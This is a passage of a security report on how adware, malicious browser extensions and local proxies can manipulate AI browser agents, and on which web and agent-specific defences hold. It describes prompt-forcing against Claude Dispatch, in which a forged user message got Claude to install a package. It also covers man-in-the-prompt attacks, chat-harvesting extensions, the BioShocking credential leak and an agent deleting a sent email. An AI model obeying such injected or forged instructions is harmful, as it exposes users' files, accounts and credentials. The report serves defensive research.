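In the test, the extension sent Claude an instruction to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, so the extension sent a reassuring message written as if by the user, and Claude went ahead. The approval requests appeared in the web page, where the extension could accept them. The package then opened the computer's Calculator app, a harmless way to show that the attacker's code had run. An attacker could have used the same method to steal files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

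Forever Security calls this technique prompt forcing. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the attacker controls the channel that carries the user's messages and can read the model's replies and respond to any doubts in them. Training a model to treat text on web pages as untrusted doesn't help much if the instruction arrives as a message from the user.

Weizman also describes a case the test did not cover. If someone signs in to the same personal Claude account at home and on a work laptop, with Dispatch turned on, a malicious extension in the home browser could send commands to the laptop, even if the employer had vetted every extension on it. Forever Security has seen this setup among its customers but reports no real attacks.

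Forever Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later and closed the report as a duplicate of an issue it had found itself. In October it told the researchers it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of that month. In early November the flaw was still exploitable, and Anthropic stated on its help page that some existing users could keep using the feature "for now". New users could no longer turn it on.

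Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. The write-up contains no test of either, so this claim has less support than the one about Dispatch.

### Changed prompts and answers

An extension can also interfere with an assistant that has no special browser privileges. When someone uses ChatGPT or Gemini in a tab, the prompt and the answer are both part of a web page, so an extension with access to that page can read and change them.

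In July 2025, LayerX gave the name "man-in-the-prompt" to attacks in which a browser extension enters its own prompts into an AI assistant and collects the answers. It demonstrated on ChatGPT and Gemini that the extension needs no special permissions. If the assistant is connected to the user's email and documents, the extension may be able to search those too. Without access to the user's accounts, the assistant can reveal little beyond the chats themselves. Vendors have no single flaw to patch, because browsers deliberately let extensions change pages.

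HTTPS doesn't prevent this because, as Unit 42 points out, an extension can intercept a request before it leaves the page, and so before the browser encrypts it. A local proxy could also read or change prompts and answers on their way to and from the vendor if the browser or app accepted its certificates.

Some of this has happened outside the laboratory. Unit 42 lists extensions from September 2025 that redirected users' prompts and searches to domains the attackers controlled. Adware has long redirected searches, but a prompt can be worth more to an advertiser because people often tell an assistant what they want and why.

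An extension that changes the assistant's answer misleads the user rather than the model. Suppose an agent correctly finds the headphones from the earlier example for $80. An extension that can edit the chat page could show the user the $95 offer instead. The user might then approve the purchase, believing the agent had compared prices, and a review of the agent's reasoning would find no error.

An extension can also cover the assistant with a fake one. The security company SquareX found that an innocent-looking extension with few permissions could lay a fake AI sidebar over the browser's real one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some serious security shortcomings*. The two sidebars looked the same, so the user might follow the fake's advice or tell it things meant for the real assistant. The article describes AI browsers besides Atlas as open to the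 same trick.

### Extensions that copy AI chats

Copying chats is the best-documented kind of interference with assistants, and it has affected far more people than any of the demonstrations. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool used by about six million people on Chrome, was collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants. An update in July 2025 had added the collection and turned it on by default, and it continued even when the VPN was off. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, bringing the total to more than eight million users.

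The extension in this case made money much as adware does. According to Koi, the data went to an affiliated company that sold it for marketing analysis. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned AI prompts, but people who had installed the extension before the update had little reason to check it.

At about the same time, another security company, OX Security, reported two extensions that copied the layout of a genuine AI sidebar tool and had about 900,000 users in total. Every 30 minutes, the extensions sent their operators the users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of open tabs.

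In both cases, the extensions read pages, as extensions have always been able to do, and didn't need a flaw in an assistant. But the pages now held much more personal information. A search history might show that someone looked up a disease, while a chat may contain their test results, questions about those results and their employer's name. People also paste personal details into chats so that an agent can fill in forms, and an extension that copies the chat gets those details even if the agent uses them safely.

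### Whether a computer with adware is lost anyway

All of these attacks require hostile software to be on the user's computer already, or on another computer linked to the same account. Hossen excluded attackers who control the browser for this reason, and Unit 42 acknowledges that people often find extension attacks uninteresting because the victim has to install something first. A sceptic could reasonably say that such a user is already compromised. Even Weizman agrees that a malicious extension can read sensitive pages and act through the user's logged-in sessions without an AI's help.

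Whether an assistant makes things worse therefore depends on what the software could do without one:

| Foothold | What it could do without an assistant | What a vulnerable assistant could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension with access to a few sites, including the assistant's | Read and change those sites | Actions on other sites where the user is signed in, and in some products files, the camera or commands on the computer |
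| Extension with access to every site | Read and change almost any page, and often act as the user there | Files, the camera or commands on the computer in some products |
| Local proxy | Read and change traffic, including logins, and usually open the user's files | Little on the same computer, but possibly other devices and services linked to the assistant |
| Code inside the browser process | Read and change decrypted pages, and usually open the user's files | Much the same as for a local proxy |

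Published demonstrations support the entries for extensions. The entries for proxies and code inside the browser are inferences from the access such software already has.

An extension with access to only a few sites gains the most from commanding the assistant. ClaudeBleed let an extension that could run on claude.ai reach Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through Claude. Without Claude, Chrome would have blocked the extension from those sites, or at least required permission for each one. The sceptic's argument fails here because the user had not given the extension that access.

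Ad-injecting extensions have usually asked for access to every page. An extension with that access can already read the user's mail in the browser, so commanding an agent that can open Gmail gives it little new access. It gains more from an agent that can reach files or programs outside the browser.

In traditional browsers, before an extension can use software to reach the local system, that software must be registered on the computer and the user must consent, as a SquareX researcher explains in TechIntelPro's *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust*. SquareX found that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, had a built-in component that could run commands on the computer without these steps, and that the perplexity.ai page could trigger it. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX said this worked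 on every Comet installation on Windows and macOS until Perplexity changed the browser in an unannounced update. SquareX added that other researchers had reproduced the attack.

Installed programs usually gain little from commanding an assistant. A program that has added a root certificate or put code into the browser normally runs outside the browser's restrictions, with at least the user's own rights, and can usually open the user's files itself. Wajam's installer, for example, collected browsing histories without help from any assistant.

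An assistant might still help an installed program reach things outside the computer. Dispatch could link a home computer to a work laptop, and many assistants can use email or documents through connections that the user set up once and may have forgotten. This adds little exposure for someone who uses one computer and signs in to everything in its browser.

What extensions gain also depends on flaws, some of which vendors have fixed. Users with up-to-date versions of Chrome or Edge should be safe from the published attacks on those browsers. LayerX and Weizman both argue that the underlying design remains, because a powerful agent still follows instructions from a page that extensions can change. LayerX, Weizman's company and Unit 42's company all sell security products and benefit from concern about this. But Google and Microsoft issued fixes, and all five vendors paid for the BragJack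 findings. This is good evidence that the basic problem was real, though it is much harder to judge how many similar flaws remain.

### Effort and blame

An agent could also make misuse easier without giving the software any new access. The four extensions Boychenko described contained code for two trading platforms. To steal from a third, their operators would have had to learn how that site worked and write more code. An agent can navigate a site from a plain-language description. LayerX's demonstrations covered three quite different services, and Claude found the right files and buttons itself.

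For most adware, though, an agent is a poor tool. A script can insert a banner or swap an affiliate code in a fraction of a second, and it does so the same way each time. An agent is slower and may refuse, and the user may notice it opening pages. The agent's vendor can also change the model's behaviour for everyone at once, which no one can do to a script already running in millions of browsers. Operators who earn a few cents per click have little reason to use an agent, but those looking for a particular document or a way into a company might have more.

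LayerX says misuse of Claude's extension is hard to detect or attribute. The request looks like the user's own to the website, and Anthropic's records would presumably show a task from the user's account. The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company Token found a similar problem in workplaces. Browser agents inherit the user's privileges, so it is hard to tell which agent acted and what its task was.

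A malicious extension can act in the user's name even without an agent, but an agent adds more possible innocent explanations for what happened. If a private file reaches an outsider, the user may have worded a request badly, or the agent may have made a mistake or obeyed text on a page. An investigator would have to rule these out before suspecting an extension that appears only to block advertisements. Chat history may help, since it can show an order the user doesn't remember giving, but whoever controls the agent may be able to remove some of the evidence. LayerX, for example, had Claude delete the email it had just sent.

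## Which existing web and platform defences carry over

Browsers and websites had defences against altered pages and stolen logins long before AI agents came into use. Most are meant to stop hostile websites or attackers on the network, so software on the user's own computer gets past many of them. The table shows what each defence can still do against the three footholds.

| Defence | Extension | Local proxy | Code inside the browser |
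| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate checks | No effect | No effect once the computer trusts the proxy's root | No effect |
| Content Security Policy (CSP) | Blocks some added scripts, unless the extension removes it | Blocks some added scripts, unless the proxy removes it | Blocks some added scripts, unless the code removes it |
| Web tripwires | Report some changes | Report some changes | Report some changes |
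| Extension store rules | Keep many bad extensions out | No effect | No effect |
| Company allowlists | Keep out unapproved extensions | Keep out unapproved programs | Keep out unapproved programs |
| Device-bound sessions | Make a copied cookie expire | Little effect while the proxy can read each new cookie | Little effect while the code is running |
| Secure password channel (a proposal) | Hides the password | No effect | No effect |

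### Certificate checks and the exception for local roots

Chrome checks the signatures, dates, key strength and permitted uses of every certificate it receives. If the certificate comes from a public authority, Chrome also requires Certificate Transparency, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* about certificates. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome and several other browsers.)

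Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. If an authority wrongly gives someone else a certificate for a bank's site, the bank can find it in the logs. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks the page and shows a warning when a public certificate comes without proof of logging.

Pinning is a narrower check, in which Chrome has a list of sites and the keys it expects for each. Chrome rejects a listed site's certificate if its chain contains none of those keys, even if the signatures are valid.

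Chrome skips both checks when the chain ends at a root that someone has added to the computer. The logs don't accept certificates from such roots, so a bank that watches the logs won't find a local proxy's substitute certificates there.

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* gives two reasons for this exception: the user has presumably consented to interception by allowing the root onto the computer, and anyone who can add a root can also change Chrome itself. The first reason fits an office laptop with a company filter, but not Lenovo's customers, who didn't know they had a new root. The second is much stronger. Wajam's operators used both proxies and code inside the browser, so a browser that refused their certificates might still have been running their code.

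The exception also lets anyone else who has the proxy's key pose as a pinned site. If browsers had enforced pins on the Lenovo laptops, they would have stopped a stranger with the Superfish key from doing this. But Superfish's own proxy, antivirus programs and company filters would also have failed on pinned sites, and many users would probably have blamed the browser.

Firefox has made the same exception by default. One user complained to Mozilla that installing a root certificate for a few private sites had removed pinning protection from the rest of the web. Firefox also had a stricter setting that always enforced pins.

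Chromium developers also discussed warning users about interception in a 2016 mailing-list thread, *Feature to warn about possible SSL snooping*. One participant argued that a warning would be "overkill" because so many people had installed intercepting proxies on purpose. A proxy designed to stay hidden could do so anyway. A discreet note in the page's security details seemed possible, but most people would never look there.

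The proxy could also pass on the site's real certificate for the browser to check. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot point out that nothing would tie that certificate to the proxy's own connection, so the browser would have to trust the proxy to send the right one. The check might have helped with careless proxies like PrivDog, but it wouldn't stop dishonest ones.

Chrome is stricter about connections that use QUIC, a newer alternative to the web's usual transport protocol, TCP. On these connections it ignores local decisions to trust a root, though it still applies local decisions to distrust one, so a proxy's substitute certificate fails. This isn't a dependable defence, because many sites don't offer QUIC and browsers go back to TCP when a QUIC connection fails.

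Other browsers built on Chromium, including some AI browsers, may have fewer of these checks. Chromium doesn't turn on Certificate Transparency for them by default, and it enforces pins only in Google's own desktop builds. Even there, pins normally stop working about ten weeks after the build date if the browser doesn't update. Google can now send out a new pin list without updating the whole browser, according to *Changes to Chromium’s public key pinning implementation*. An AI browser might therefore accept a wrongly issued public certificate that Chrome would reject. This difference doesn't affect adware with a local root, which gets past these checks in Chrome as well.

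An agent is little better or worse than a person at noticing intercepted traffic. A model that receives only the page's text doesn't see the browser's padlock, but people couldn't detect interception from the padlock either. The software around an agent could check who signed the certificate on every visit, which few people would do, but the basic agent loop doesn't include this check.

### CSP and web tripwires

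A CSP works best against adware that makes the browser fetch an injection library from elsewhere, as most ad injectors did in 2014. It does much less against an extension that bundles its own script, because browsers don't apply the page's policy to that script. Wajam and several recent extensions removed the policy.

A site can also ask the browser to report anything that breaks its policy. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, describes how an unfamiliar domain in these reports led Report URI, a company that collects them, to a campaign that was redirecting a customer's visitors. Many shops don't make full use of these reports. Magento, a program for running online shops, has included a policy by default since version 2.3.5. It enforces the policy on payment pages, but on most others it only reports violations, and only if the shop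 has set an address for the reports. The request for reports is part of the policy, so adware that removes the policy also stops the reports.

CSP covers fewer of the risks when an agent is using the browser, because it controls scripts and frames but not text. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that filters that remove scripts from users' comments can miss instructions to an agent, because these can be written in ordinary prose. False text on a page may mislead a person, but an agent may also act on it within seconds.

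Some sites use a web tripwire, a script that checks the page after the browser has loaded it and reports any differences from what the site expects. Google used a similar script to measure ad injection in 2014, which showed that the method can work on a very large scale.

Tripwires can detect changes made by an extension, a proxy or code inside the browser. But they run in the same browser as the adware, which could remove them or falsify their reports. A permanent tripwire on a bank's site would give adware operators more reason to try this than Google's short study did. A missing report could be a sign of tampering, although reports also go missing when people close pages early or lose their connections.

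A tripwire sends its report to the website, so neither the user nor the agent learns of a page change unless the site tells them. Agents may also cause false alarms. For example, when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Claude in Chrome, it could run its own scripts in pages, and a tripwire might mistake any resulting changes for adware.

### Checks that rely on a person

Browsers leave some decisions to the user. They wait for a click or key press before a page can open a pop-up, ask before a site can use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. Iqbal points out that these checks assume a person performs each action and sees each page.

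An agent changes the result most for defences that rely on the user's clicks or attention. If the browser treats an agent's click as the user's, a check that requires a user's click passes even though no person made the decision. The address bar helps only if the software around the agent gives the model the address and the model uses it.

Password managers work better because they offer only the passwords saved for the current site's domain. An agent on a phishing site normally won't get the bank's password from one. Saved addresses and payment cards aren't tied to one site, which may be why Comet could fill them in on a fake Walmart shop. The domain check also doesn't help when adware has altered the bank's real page, because the domain is correct. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent doesn't need to read the stored passwords if it can use autofill or a session where the user is already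 logged in.

Running the agent in a separate browser avoids the user's extensions, but it can give the agent more access to the computer's files. Shapira and colleagues found that agents with a clean local browser typically run with ordinary file access, while agents that run as extensions need the user's permission for it. A user who chooses a separate browser to escape adware should also check which files the agent can open.

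### Keeping adware out and removing it

The defences in this group work the same way whether a person or an agent reads the page. For example, when an extension store rejects a bad extension, it protects both.

Limits on where extensions can come from are the best-measured defence. Ad injection on Chrome fell after Google closed outside routes for installing extensions in 2014, although other causes may have contributed, and none of Urban's 16,000 samples successfully added an extension to Firefox. These limits don't apply to programs that install a proxy or put code into the browser.

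They also leave many powerful extensions in the stores, though most of these are probably not malicious. Gautam and colleagues collected 101,414 extensions from the Chrome Web Store in August and September 2022 and read their permissions. They found 12,576 that could run scripts on any page, 55 of them with at least 500,000 users. Another 1,410 couldn't do that but could read the contents of any outgoing request.

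Permissions somewhat limit the damage a compromised extension can do. Gautam and colleagues argue that someone who compromises an extension through its supply chain can't change its existing permissions. That is true of an attacker who puts malicious code in a library the extension uses, but not of someone who buys the extension or takes over the developer's account. QuickLens's new owners, for example, asked users to grant it more permissions.

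Companies can go further and allow only approved extensions and programs. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by the network security company Cato, which found that 87 of 551 Chrome extensions on its customers' networks were malicious. They also spoke to staff at a password manager company that advises customers to block every extension except its own. This is sensible for a browser in which an agent will use important accounts, though it means giving up ad blockers, which many people would miss.

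An allowlist doesn't help if an approved extension later turns malicious, as happened to customers of Cyberhaven. It also covers only the company's computers, so it wouldn't stop an extension on a home computer from sending tasks to a work laptop through a shared Claude account. Because browsers read company policies from the computer, installed software might try to change them. Google lists "hardening against local policy tampering" among the features of Chrome's paid business edition.

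Chrome also warns about some downloads, depending on the file type, the user's settings, company policy, and the verdict of Safe Browsing, Google's service for flagging dangerous sites and files. Rules against unwanted software similarly depend on someone recognising the program and judging that it breaks them. Most antivirus scanners missed new samples of Wajam in the first hour, and the licence screens and checkboxes of bundled programs make it harder to judge whether they break the rules.

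Browsers can block foreign code from their own processes, but they can't guarantee that the block will hold. Chrome's block on Wajam's component lasted about a month. Chromium's threat model, the list of attacks it tries to stop, excludes infected computers and code that other programs load into Chrome. A program with the user's rights can replace the browser's files, change its settings and read its data, so no application can reliably defend itself against one. Blocking is still worthwhile, because it makes adware operators work harder and keeps out careless software that crashes the browser.

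A browser maker can also block a bad root. Chrome rejects any certificate that chains to or through a blocked authority, and it can receive new lists of revoked certificates without a full update. This works well in a case like Superfish, where every laptop had the same root and key, but it would do little against adware that creates a new key on each computer. The user or an administrator can also mark a root as untrusted in Windows or macOS, and Chrome will then stop trusting it too. Since version 134, Chrome has included a certificate manager where the user can see and change which roots the browser trusts.

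Agents add one risk to this group, because an agent that can run installers or accept permission requests might itself let adware in, much as Claude installed an unfamiliar package in the Dispatch demonstration.

### Sessions tied to one computer

A session cookie normally works for whoever has it. Strong passwords and second factors don't change this, because the result of even the most careful login is a short string of characters that a thief can copy. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make the copy much less useful. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how they work:

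1. When the user logs in, the browser uses the computer's security hardware to create a pair of keys for that session. The private key can't leave the computer. The browser sends the public key to the site.
2. The site gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove to the site that it has access to the private key.

Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it. Each session has its own key, so sites can't use the keys to follow a person from one site to another.

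DBSC became available in Chrome 146 for Windows in April 2026. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that it was on by default for Workspace customers. Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, reported its extension to Macs in August.

Websites have to add support too, and Google has done most of the work so far. Helme describes Report URI as one of the first sites outside Google to use DBSC in production. It began offering DBSC to 1% of logins in July 2026 and reached 100% on 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were tied to a device. Its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so a typical site might see a lower share. In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* that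 the web hosting company Vercel was also introducing DBSC.

Ackerman and colleagues report that Google has seen a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by DBSC, but they give no figure. The result is plausible because DBSC directly targets the way thieves use stolen cookies. DBSC would also weaken the recent extensions that copied cookies from cryptocurrency exchanges and workplace platforms, if those sites adopted it. It covers only cookies, so it wouldn't protect a login token that a site stores elsewhere in the browser.

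Some users won't get this protection. According to Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome can go back to an ordinary long-lived cookie, if the site still provides one, when the computer lacks suitable hardware or the user's settings block the short-lived cookie. This avoids locking people out, but a thief can use the long-lived cookie.

#### Why the session is still open to misuse

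DBSC doesn't stop anyone from using the session on the computer it is bound to. If the user is logged in to the headphone shop and an extension's script on the page submits an order, the browser attaches a valid cookie, renewing it first if necessary, so the script doesn't need to see the cookie or the key. The same happens when an agent clicks "Buy now" because of something the adware wrote.

W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from the web's main standards organisation, lists an attacker using the session while on the user's computer as something DBSC won't prevent. During that time, any program that runs as the user can probably get the security hardware to sign with the key, even though the program can't copy it. A local proxy that reads the traffic can also see each new cookie as it arrives.

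DBSC gives the most protection to someone who logs in on a clean computer and picks up adware later. If malicious software is already in the browser at login, it can tie the session to a key that the attacker controls. Adware that came preinstalled, as on the Lenovo laptops, would have been present before the user first logged in.

Single sign-on, in which one account opens many sites, creates a related gap. If the user is already signed in to that account, malware may be able to start a session on another site without a password and attach its own key to that session. The W3C draft addresses this by requiring the second site to use the same key as the first. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed this fix as future work.

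W3C also expects DBSC to make malware easier to detect, because malware that can't take the session away has to act on the user's own computer. An agent may reduce this benefit. Security software might notice a strange program controlling the browser, but an agent is supposed to open pages and click, and its requests come from the right computer with the right cookie. DBSC could make agents more attractive to attackers, who could use one to exploit a session they can't take elsewhere. There is no published evidence yet that attackers have switched from stealing sessions to using agents.

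With DBSC, a cloud browser can't keep using a session from a copied cookie, so an agent needs its own login there or has to work in the user's browser, which adware may have altered.

### A password channel that extensions can't read

Logging in exposes the password. When a password manager fills in a form, the password enters the DOM, where any script on the page can read it. When the browser sends the form, some extensions can also read the password in the outgoing request.

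Gautam and colleagues designed a way to close both gaps, building on a proposal Stock and Johns made about ten years earlier. The password manager puts a random stand-in on the page, and the browser replaces it with the real password after the last point at which extensions can read the request. Before the replacement, the password manager and the browser check where the password is going, for example that the connection is secure and that the site and form field are the expected ones.

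The researchers built this into Firefox and the password manager Bitwarden. They then tried and failed to steal passwords with scripts on a test page and with extensions that had full access to requests. While trying, they noticed that an attacker might send the password to a page on the same site that displays whatever it receives, which is why the checks include the name of the field.

They also compared logins on 573 popular sites in the modified Firefox and ordinary Firefox. The requests matched on 554 sites, or 97%. On the other 19, the site's own script changed the password before sending it, for example by scrambling it, so the replacement failed. Users would have to enter their passwords by hand on those sites, without the protection. The replacement took about 0.44 seconds per login.

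A second version protects FIDO2, the standard behind security keys and passkeys. FIDO2 resists ordinary phishing, but earlier research showed that a malicious script or extension can tamper with the messages between the site and the key to trick the user into approving the attacker's login or to register the attacker's own key to the account. In the new design, the browser passes the real values between the site and the key and gives the page and extensions only dummy ones. The modified browser stopped the known attacks, which worked in an ordinary browser. Each website would have to change two or three lines of code.

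Both versions protect against page scripts and extensions. A local proxy would still receive the real password because it decrypts the request after the browser sends it. Code inside the browser could presumably reach the password too.

The password version could be quite useful for agents. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude in Chrome could read a masked password. With the new channel, it would find only the random stand-in, so an altered page couldn't trick it into revealing the real password. Google's password manager already logs in for Chrome's agent without giving Gemini the password, but that alone doesn't hide the password from extensions. The new channel protects a password only if the password manager fills in the form. An agent that types a password from the chat would expose it, as a person typing it would.

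The channel remains a proposal. Staff at several browser makers told Gautam and colleagues that they were open to it but didn't know when they would have time to build it. The researchers planned to seek a W3C standard. Even if browsers adopt it, it would protect only the login. Once the user is signed in, an extension or a misled agent can act in the session without knowing the password.

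## Which defences built for agents hold when the browser is altered

Most defences for browser agents aim to stop hostile text on a web page from steering the model. They also depend on the browser, which usually delivers the page, the user's task and the user's approval to the agent. Adware can change the page, and in the attacks on Claude in Chrome and Dispatch, extensions also supplied false tasks and false approvals. A defence that works well against a hostile website may therefore work badly on a computer with adware, depending on which of these inputs it relies on.

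### Scanning pages for instructions

One defence is to scan each page for injected instructions before the agent reads it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model to do this, using examples of attacks and harmless pages.

When the agent fetches a web page, an email or anything else an outsider could have written, its software sends the raw content to the scanner. The scanner splits long pages into pieces and checks them while the agent plans its next step. If the scanner flags any piece, the software withholds the whole page and tells the agent that it has blocked something, without repeating the attack.

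The researchers tested the scanner on 3,680 pages built from real web text. It caught 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless pages, in under a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds at the same job and was less accurate. An agent may read dozens of pages in one task, so missing 16% of attacks still leaves a good deal of risk.

The scanner did worse on attacks in parts of the page where its training examples had none. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms (1 is perfect), fell from 0.905 to 0.788. On the same test, more than 20 models averaged about 85% accuracy on blunt commands and about 75% on instructions disguised as ordinary content. The note in Hossen's experiments read like routine office workflow, so it would probably be one of the harder cases.

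This defence doesn't need the page to be genuine. In the researchers' threat model, "only the AI browser agent itself is trusted", and the attacker may control a website completely. If an extension or a local proxy adds an instruction to a page, the scanner should check it along with the rest of the page. The defence still depends on the task and the approval being genuine, because the scanner checks only what comes from outside.

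The scanner also checks only text, and only for instructions. The $95 "Best offer" panel from the earlier example contains no instruction for the scanner to flag. Flagging every misleading offer would block much of ordinary online shopping.

### Hiding or isolating what outsiders wrote

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the agent, so the defence doesn't have to recognise attacks. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ask website owners to label the parts of a page they can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. The agent then sees a placeholder instead of each labelled part.

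If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it sends a question to a second model, which can read the text but can't act. The second model can answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An agent could find out whether a review mentions poor battery life, but an instruction in the review couldn't reach the agent.

The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacks had 12 different goals, such as deleting a project or adding a stranger to one. They succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's prompt, and never with masking. When the researchers wrongly labelled a single element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%, so the defence depends on correct labels.

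Masking made tasks 1.05 to 1.84 times as expensive, depending on the model and the type of task. On GitLab, agents couldn't complete four of 41 kinds of task because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name. The researchers solved this by adding a prompt that asks the user to approve the text first.

Few sites have such labels, so the researchers also had a language model guess them from the page's structure, with all the text removed. The model missed about 7% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, but almost none on Reddit.

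The guarantee doesn't cover a computer with adware. Nikolić and colleagues exclude "threats outside the web/LLM boundary (e.g., browser or OS compromise)". They also exclude scripts that rewrite the DOM while the page is open, which is how most injected advertisements appeared in 2014. A site owner can't label a panel that adware adds later. Guessed labels might catch the panel if it looked like an advertisement in the page's structure, but the researchers didn't test this.

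INTACT, a system by Iqbal, uses Iqbal's tool for tracing which script wrote each element, rather than relying on the site's labels. It also records what each element can do. For example, a link can open a page, but a heading can't. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time and has it decide whether the task requires that element. The model can act only on the element it is being shown, so if that element is a note reading "click the button below", the model can't click the button. The software around the model asks the user for approval before acting on anything that came from a third party.

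Iqbal added one attack to each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey any instruction it found, to simulate a model that has been fully persuaded. An ordinary planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each would at most have led to a request for the user's consent.

INTACT has several costs:

- **Lost tasks.** On 3.7% of tasks, an AI judge rated only the ordinary planner's plan as suitable. Iqbal didn't carry out the plans, so the real loss could be different.
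- **No comparisons.** The planner can't compare values in different elements, so it is poorly suited to finding the cheapest headphones.
- **Time.** Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running the steps in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds.
- **Prompts.** About one harmless task in ten would have led to a request for consent. In more than half of these cases, the agent was answering a cookie or privacy notice.

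In principle, INTACT's authorship tracing is well suited to defending against adware. If it identified the "Best offer" panel as a third party's work, the agent would need the user's agreement before clicking "Buy now". But Iqbal assumes that the user, the browser and the software around the model are "trustworthy and uncompromised", and INTACT doesn't yet trace content that browser extensions inject. It also trusts whatever arrives in the site's own responses, which a local proxy may have changed. Iqbal suggests moving the tracing into the browser itself, where page scripts couldn't tamper with it, though code in the browser process still could.

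### Checking the tools a page offers

Masking and isolation deal with what a page contains. WebMCP, the protocol through which a site offers tools to agents, needs a further check, because a script on the page can replace a real tool with a false one. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two layers. First, the browser gives each script a credential for the tools it registers, and only a script with that credential can change or remove them. Second, a model with no access to tools reads the descriptions and results of suspicious tools before the main agent does.

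The first layer stopped all 20 attempts to replace or remove a real tool, which had all succeeded without it. The second dealt with instructions hidden in tools:

| Where the instruction was | Successful attacks without a defence | With browser labels only | With both layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool's description | 69 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Tool's result | 42 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

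Labels alone didn't help because the browser gives a credential to any script that registers a tool, including an advertising script that runs as part of the site. The system can show that the same script still controls a tool, but not that the site's owner trusts that script. An adware injection library would presumably get a credential too.

The system also handled instructions that remain after their source is gone. In one test, a tool on the first page contained an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the tool reduced successful attacks only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's history. When the system also treated the tool's remaining text as untrusted, none of the attacks succeeded. A similar rule might help an agent after the user removes adware, if the agent's software could tell which text the adware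 had added.

The near-perfect results are for fixed attacks. An attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 attacks past it. The agent completed 61 of 80 tasks without any attack and 56 of 80 under attack with both layers, a difference small enough to be chance.

Lee and colleagues say that "extensions are out of scope" because extensions run under different rules from page scripts. Their tests used a JavaScript stand-in for the browser's part. They didn't evaluate the design's confirmation window for the riskiest actions.

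### What vendors' own results leave out

AI companies also train their models to ignore injected instructions, and describe the results in the system cards they publish with new models. Zhang and colleagues report that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models both describe this training as one of several layers of defence. Hossen notes that vendors of browser agents still report some successful attacks with their defences in place. According to Iqbal, OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

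A low attack success rate in a system card is good news, but it's hard to know how far it applies elsewhere. Many of the companies' tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The rate also depends on how strong the attacks are. Nikolić and colleagues found that the original attacks from WASP, a public benchmark, no longer worked on recent models, and they had to strengthen the attacks to get the 17% rate.

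Testing an attack only once can understate the risk from adware, which gets many attempts if it changes every page a user visits. Iqbal took 20 attacks that the ordinary planner hadn't followed and ran each one twice more. The planner followed 18 of them at least once. Iqbal had told this model to obey, so the result is weak evidence of how well a normal model would resist.

A test that only places hostile text on a page also misses much of what adware can do. It doesn't measure how the model responds to a forged message in the user's name, as in the Dispatch demonstration, or cover an extension that uses an assistant's camera or file access without involving the model.

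### Asking the user first

Other defences let the model read the page but limit what it can do. The most familiar is to ask the user before taking a sensitive action. In June 2026, LayerX argued for asking more often after an attack it called BioShocking worked on all six products it tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

The attack used a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agents accepted that wrong answers won the game, the page told them to fetch a code from another address. That address led to a GitHub repository where the user was signed in, and the agents copied login details from it and gave them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless file for the test. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none of the agents recognised the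 last step as theft.

LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it and the three smaller companies never replied. Anthropic tried to fix the problem, but LayerX says the patch failed. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, and Malwarebytes reports that the fix blocks LayerX's demonstration.

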